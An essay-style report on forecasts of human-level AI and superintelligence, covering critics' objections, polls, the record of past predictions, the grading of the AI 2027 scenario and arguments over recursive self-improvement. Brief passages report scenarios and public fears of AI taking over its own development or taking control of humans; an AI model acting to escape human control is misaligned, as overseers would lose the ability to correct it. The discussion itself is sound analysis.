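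It is harder to say whether the bottlenecks would hold once superintelligence existed. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. Such AI would have to think much as people do, and a company that followed its advice might no longer change at human speed. Bottlenecks that come from habit or bad management would probably ease first. But a trial that tests whether patients relapse within five years has to last five years, and a cleverer researcher could shorten it only by finding another measure.

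In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), concentrates on physical delays. He believed in rapid AI self-improvement until he began making hardware, when suppliers sent the wrong part or a chip warped in the oven. The cheap way to ship goods from China takes three weeks by boat, and a chip takes three months to make in a factory where people are "barely in the loop". He argues that greater intelligence would not change this. He still thinks that machines or some hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

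Hotz's three months matter a great deal if every improvement in AI needs new chips, but much less if better software can improve AI on the chips companies already own. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether software can do this.

Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who reviewed MacLeod's novel, suggested in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict, and transformed how people lived and thought. He also pointed to markets and modern bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which kept expanding and treated people as disposable.

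Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it fits the looser definitions of the singularity well. It doesn't meet Vinge's requirement of greater-than-human intelligence, and Good's machines would design far more intelligent successors, which neither markets nor bureaucracies have done. If technology has already transformed human life once within about a century, as in Shalizi's comparison, some sceptics can no longer dismiss a second transformation merely because it would be unprecedented.

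### What current systems lack

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He said that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and that the domed cities and jet-pack commuting people imagined when he was a child had never arrived. He also denied that processing power alone would solve every problem. Forecasters can now point to what AI systems have done, so critics have to be more specific about what is missing.

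Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, sets out the calculation he uses. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word. At three bytes each they come to 60–90 terabytes, or roughly 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about two megabytes a second to the brain:

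16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much raw data through sight as the largest language models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that more text and larger models will not be enough for human-level intelligence.

But the calculation counts bytes without measuring what anyone learns from them. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children born blind learn to reason without sight. Developers also train models by having them solve problems in coding and mathematics, so AI need not be limited to what it can learn from reading.

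The most striking result of that kind of training came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, Lean users confirmed a day after the announcement that the code proved the original statement without hidden assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check.

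A week before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, forecasters expected one in 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof makes it very hard to maintain that language models only recombine text they have seen. Aaronson (2026) mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics had applied to such models since 2021, in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

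Nobody yet understands why the proof works. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain.

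Elon Musk said the result showed that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users responded that 17-year-olds have also had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars better than human drivers already carry paying passengers.

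LeCun is right that AI needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive. But driving isn't intellectual work, and a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't need to do it. A better objection to Musk is that producing one proof, however great, is far from surpassing the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes an objection closer to this one in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that current AI could have found it alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work throughout. He and Claude also had the proof assistant Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had spent years building. Medicine and business have no equivalent, because nobody can formally verify a diagnosis or a business plan.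 The proof reminded Marcus of 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov using methods that turned out to be useful for little else.

Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit, saying that he brought it to the right starting point and it then "far outpaced" him near the end. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude for many other kinds of work. In Mowshowitz's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that the method depends on checking but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the method to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI.

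Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, goes further than Yudkowsky. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, where he thinks the models mostly lacked specialist knowledge and context. That is an optimistic reading of a single result in mathematics. When OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that its system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

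Kapoor and colleagues have tried to test whether AI's success carries over to work that a computer can't check. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This supports Marcus, but in *At a glance* Narayanan and Kapoor call it early evidence from two case studies. The agents also ran on models that companies have since replaced with better ones.

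### Whom the forecasts serve

LeCun also questions the forecasters' motives. On 22 November he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating AI's dangers so that governments would ban open models (ones that anyone can download and run) and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that in July Amodei had denied wanting this. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good.

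Other critics focus on ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a family of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose ideas they trace to eugenics. They would prefer developers to build systems with a defined purpose, which people can test. The science writer Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires use implausible visions of superintelligence and space colonies to justify their power.

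In an October 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven likened belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because believers can adjust the story whenever events don't go as planned. That is a fair criticism of Altman's singularity, which has no tipping point, but a less fair one of the AI Futures Project, which defined its milestones in advance.

Hotz makes the related complaint that much of *AI 2027* came true only because people believed it. He is thinking of regulation, where this is plausible because officials read such scenarios. Belief can't raise an AI system's score on METR's tasks as directly, although it can attract money to the companies that build these systems.

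Some people have suffered for taking the forecasts seriously, which is hard to explain if the forecasts are only marketing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers he saw, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported in November that he had pledged to donate his equity, in the week that the company first sold shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, cites a Financial Times report that some staff at leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared that their work could cause serious harm.

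LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In the same interview he called Amodei "deluded", which is hard to reconcile with his later accusation that Amodei exaggerates the danger to stay in control. LeCun recently founded his own AI company, so he isn't a disinterested judge of his competitors either.

The company heads' calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November for an industry-wide cap on AI development. Wang wrote that the whole field would probably have to proceed very differently, but didn't say what Meta would change. A rule that binds everyone can help the companies already in front, and LeCun suspects Amodei of wanting this. Acting alone is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*,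 Anthropic did so when it took some of the steps that Amodei wanted Congress to require of everyone.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, putting a number on a speculation makes it look better founded than it is. This criticism applies even to estimates made sincerely.

### What the public believes

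If warnings about superintelligence are marketing, they haven't made AI popular. In mid-March 2026 Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by phone, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year before (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society, but people were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

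Most Americans doubt AI's benefits, but many expect it to become very powerful. YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults online for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) gives the wording. 64% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a ...", and 63% thought the same of a statement that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.

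However, 61% of the same people thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass people and that it would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. Many respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable and had no settled view on superintelligence, although someone could hold both opinions, since people often fail to control things less intelligent than themselves.

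These questions set no deadline, but Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on one with a rough time frame. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 53% expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. This figure isn't directly comparable with the expert panel's 23% for rapid progress, because the panel was judging a far more extreme scenario. The same experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, which a voter might well call a lot of change. The poll therefore can't show whether the public expects superintelligence earlier or later than experts do.

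In the Fox News poll, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults in mid-September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more respondents worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop development completely, because most thought the country had to compete with China and hoped for medical discoveries.

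By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Experts may hold similar views, since more than half of the 103 AI researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

The public and AI researchers seem further apart on extinction. In the ABC News poll, 33% of Americans (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans) saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would cause human extinction. AI researchers in 2023 gave a median chance of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. But the poll respondents chose a label rather than a number, and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone will die could reasonably call that a high risk.

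## How past forecasts have turned out

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it, so sceptics reasonably doubt the next one. Forecasters have also underestimated AI, especially in recent years. Those errors are harder to see than missed dates, because a prediction for 2050 can be proved too late only if human-level AI arrives before then.

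### The early dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion", but it took forty years. In the same talk he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In his most quoted prediction, from 1960, he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

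Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more cautious in 1961: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he went further, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, read these predictions in their original context and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as handling objects in rough surroundings or dealing with customers face to face. He may not have meant a machine that matched people at everything, but he was still wrong, because the machines of 1980 couldn't do most human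 work at any price.

The most extreme prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". In the same article, Life gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

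In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved about 15 years later, from 20 years away to about 24.

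These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought they would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022. Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one specialised job, such as configuring computer orders. So it is an exaggeration to say the field has promised human-level AI in every decade since the 1950s.

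Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, a window with about four years left. He was right that it would not come before 2005. He was less careful in his abstract, where he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complicated work of designing it, and nothing would ever "wake up". That didn't happen either. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Vinge will have made one of the best long-range forecasts in the field. If the researchers who gave 2042 in AI Impacts' latest survey are right, he was at least a decade too early.

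### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey, so a survey of dozens of people counted as much as one person's forecast. If someone had given a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

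Predicted dates for AI commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) expected AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their predicted waits were similar to those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

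The comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained with both men's agreement. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. It didn't record whether the person making it was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec had each made several predictions and were in both groups. Armstrong then recounted the predictions made since 2000, using four groups that Grace's team had defined:

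| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10–25-year range, either because they knew more about the problem or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

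A preference for twenty years doesn't have to be a bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks nobody knows what is missing, and gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any particular year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 20 years is

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

so her median forecast is 20 years. If you ask her again ten years later, and AI still hasn't arrived, she can consistently say 20 years again. A long run of failures should make her lower the 3.4% somewhat, but each repetition of "twenty years" isn't a separate mistake. AI Impacts likewise sees weak evidence of a cluster around 20 years and little evidence that a bias causes it.

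Armstrong and Sotala also tested an idea close to the "rapture of the nerds". In 2007, Kevin Kelly had proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, it was possible to estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

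That result counts against Kelly's version of the charge, but not against a weaker one. Someone who hopes that AI will save her only needs it to arrive before she dies. At thirty, she could predict it in twenty years, well before the likely end of her life. An honest forecaster of the same age could make the same prediction, so we can't tell from forecasters' ages what motivates them.

### Kurzweil's scorecards

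In October 2010 Kurzweil published *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His admirers usually report that 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu, a blogger who reviewed the records of several futurists, disputes that figure.

Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions were much harsher. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers later made 3,078 separate judgements of 105 of those. (Daniel Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz were among them.) The first row of the table is Kurzweil's own count, the next two come from *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the last comes from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

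| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | At most 14% |
| 2009 | First group of volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from vague wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes his predictions as hard to score and cites a tally of his own that covers 108 predictions instead of 147. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that vagueness can also hurt him, because graders who misunderstand a prediction in effect replace it with a random one, and most random predictions about the future are false. But the two groups of volunteers differed by only 12 points in the share of predictions they rated true, and Kurzweil's figure is more than 40 points above both.

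His predictions about virtual reality were his least accurate. He expected that by 2019 people would routinely make phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the other person seemed to be in the room, and that an artificial sense of touch would be widely available. These failures are weak evidence about his date for human-level AI, because a forecaster can be wrong about headsets and still be right about neural networks. They are better evidence that his forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. His twenty-year predictions did considerably worse than his ten-year ones, though different people graded the two sets, and his 2029 forecast looked further ahead than either.

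### Dates that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, although the AI experts were less so.

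Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks have been both too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares survey forecasts for a list of milestones with what happened. Researchers expected that by 2026 AI would write simple sorting programs in Python and give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But they also expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, and neither had happened when Asterisk made the comparison. AI tended to manage text-only tasks earlier than forecast and physical tasks later.

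The forecast that was once most influential among people worried about AI also looks too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model used the brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level system, and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson, which accounted for AI improving itself, moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now feels late. According to the post, Cotra's biological comparisons, the most speculative part of the model, held up well. The errors seem to be in the more ordinary inputs, which John Crox checked against data from 2020 to 2025 in a 2025 review.

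Nobody can yet be sure that 2043 is too late, but Cotra herself, who now works at METR, has become much more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

She was responding to the same METR report that surprised the AI Futures Project. Even in its most aggressive forecast, the project had put the chance of the speed-up below 4%, but it soon believed the speed-up had happened. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times, so one such surprise could be bad luck, but Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and the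 researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

However, this miss is less certain than the one about the Olympiad, because the outcome is itself an estimate. METR thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but said it would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the factor on a multiplicative scale, AI's contribution is

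2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. The same sum gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. A speed-up of 1.2 would probably not have surprised the group's model much. Outsiders also can't check the 80%, since Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains.

### Grading *AI 2027*

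*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded before its scenario has played out. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

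| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group arrived at 65% by combining predictions of the same kind, then averaging across the kinds. Treating every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate. Such grades can also depend heavily on which version of a forecast is used for comparison. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's original model, but only 66% of the pace in its published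 graph, because the graph contained an error.

The group also gave itself a poor grade for its forecast of how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about where the scenario had started. In a later reply to Second Thoughts' outside check of the grading, one author said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up.

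In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. The scenario now looked too slow to them, though they had found it too fast nine months earlier. The two grades measure different things, since the first averaged many predictions about 2025 and the second concerns one estimate at one company. Naam uses a third measure, the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario still far too fast.

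Some of the scenario's claims cannot be graded yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong objected that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is "aligned", meaning it reliably has the aims its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. Two of the mistakes it lists were dates he set too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected largely failed to appear. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge, but the 2021 post still counts in Kokotajlo's favour.

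It is also the post of a single forecaster, whom people now remember because he did well. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews regrets dismissing acquaintances who staked their careers on AI and went on to help found its leading companies and research groups. His regret seems justified, but people who bet theirs on technologies that failed are much harder to recall, and a fair record would include them.

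### Why experts in AI are not experts in its future

According to Armstrong and Sotala's summary of psychological research, experts judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. They judge poorly on unique problems where feedback comes late or never.

An AI researcher may learn within days that a training method has failed. But if she predicts human-level AI in twenty years, she has to wait twenty years to find out whether she was right, and she could test only two such forecasts in a forty-year career. She can't learn from earlier cases either, because nobody has built a human-level AI before. She may therefore be outstanding at building models and still know very little about when human-level AI will arrive.

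Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a known kind of work, from progress by insight, which takes a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well. Even video games, which require plenty of creative work, usually come out roughly when their makers say they will. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote in 2012 that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such proofs will come, and took the problem's age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected it to take about nine more years.

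People who follow a field closely can also underestimate a big change in it. 一色 (2026), who edits a Japanese site for AI developers, recalls in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that he first thought people were making too much fuss about ChatGPT. He had followed deep learning for years and saw only the next step in a familiar technology. He soon decided that it had been a major turning point, and he suspects that people will also recognise human-level AI in hindsight.

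The record is also a poor sample of what experts believed. People who expect AI in 2100 seldom publish a date, because they have less reason to than people who expect it soon. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one interviewer's subjects from 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts estimates that such effects make public forecasts too early by less than a decade, which is small compared with the fifty-year gaps between individual predictions.

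Forecasters can get feedback sooner by also predicting nearer events. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, for instance, can be checked within months, and Redwood Research had put the chance at about 6%. But short-range results are hard to convert into long-range dates. Many forecasters overestimated how AI would score on benchmarks in 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expresses doubt that forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result. Some people who expect human-level AI to arrive late also expect high scores, because they think benchmarks reveal little about how close it is. The forecasters Epoch AI assessed predicted that the year's best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88%, and it was 81%, but they also predicted only about half the revenue that the AI companies earned.

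### How to correct a new forecast

It is tempting to take a forecaster's date and add a standard allowance for optimism. The history of *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong. In February 2026 its authors worked out what would happen if the world continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has AI take over its own development during 2027, which begins 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become

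21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

and the takeover begins around the end of 2027. It would finish in mid-2029, and a further allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The correction was careful and used the forecasters' own errors. Nine months later they thought it pointed in the wrong direction.

No other fixed correction does better across the whole record. Adding twenty years to every forecast would have improved Simon's and Minsky's predictions but made the survey dates for writing Python or answering questions much less accurate. Moving every date earlier, on the grounds that recent forecasts have been too late, would have made the dates for folding laundry less accurate.

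The record supports wider ranges. In 1959, Good gave his forecast a margin of a factor of one and a half either way, and the whole range passed without an artificial brain. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, went to the other extreme in 1977 and said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". That range is unlikely to be wrong, but it is too wide to plan with. A useful range lies between the two, and recent revisions suggest how wide it should be. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 because of new evidence, most of it from a single report. Another report could move the date by three more years in either direction.

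Widening a forecast to reflect greater uncertainty adds probability to the early years as well as the late ones, so sceptics are wrong when they argue, as they often do, that AI must be far away because the subject is so uncertain. Simon should have given more weight to slow progress, and the superforecasters of 2022 to fast progress. Someone who now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should still allow a substantial chance that it comes in the 2030s or later, and someone who expects it in 2045 should allow a real chance that it comes within a few years.

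## Whether AI can speed up its own development

People who expect superintelligence in 2027 and people who expect it in the 2040s mostly agree that AI now helps with AI research. They disagree about what will happen as it takes over more of that work. If every improvement makes the next one come sooner, decades of progress could fit into a few years. But ideas may get harder to find, and progress could then slow even after AI had taken over the research entirely.

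Writers use the usual name for this process, recursive self-improvement, to mean very different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Other definitions require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster without anyone adding more people or chips. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case where ability grows to infinity in a finite time.

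Neither of these follows automatically once AI does all the research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its definition requires the gains from one round to add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code, since the process could run through people, AI agents and data centres together. AI doing more of a company's work every month isn't enough to meet the definition, because the work might not go any faster.

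### The argument premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers gave I. J. Good's argument its most careful form in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He writes "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

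1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, before too long. Each of his premises holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He uses "soon" to mean within decades and "before long" to mean within centuries, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still think a forecast for 2027 is absurd.

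For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. He also argues that the brain is a physical system, which a computer could in principle imitate.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one they can improve to produce a more intelligent AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible in this sense, because parents can't adjust the method to get a much more intelligent child. Training a neural network looks far more extendible, because developers can add data and computing power and improve their training techniques.

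According to the third premise, if people could build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to superintelligence. This requires a gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and recognises that opponents are most likely to object to it. He supports it by observing that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer.

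Turing's case shows that a small difference can matter a great deal at one point on the scale, but not that the same is true all the way up. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine in this series builds a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started it.

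### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it would be very unusual for growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He therefore thinks that believers need very strong evidence for it, and that David Chalmers and others haven't provided such evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in farming and medicine. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the problems left for a machine twice as good at research might be more than twice as hard.

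The reply is that chips kept improving at a steady rate throughout this period because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI does the research, better AI supplies the extra effort without more hiring. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even though ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

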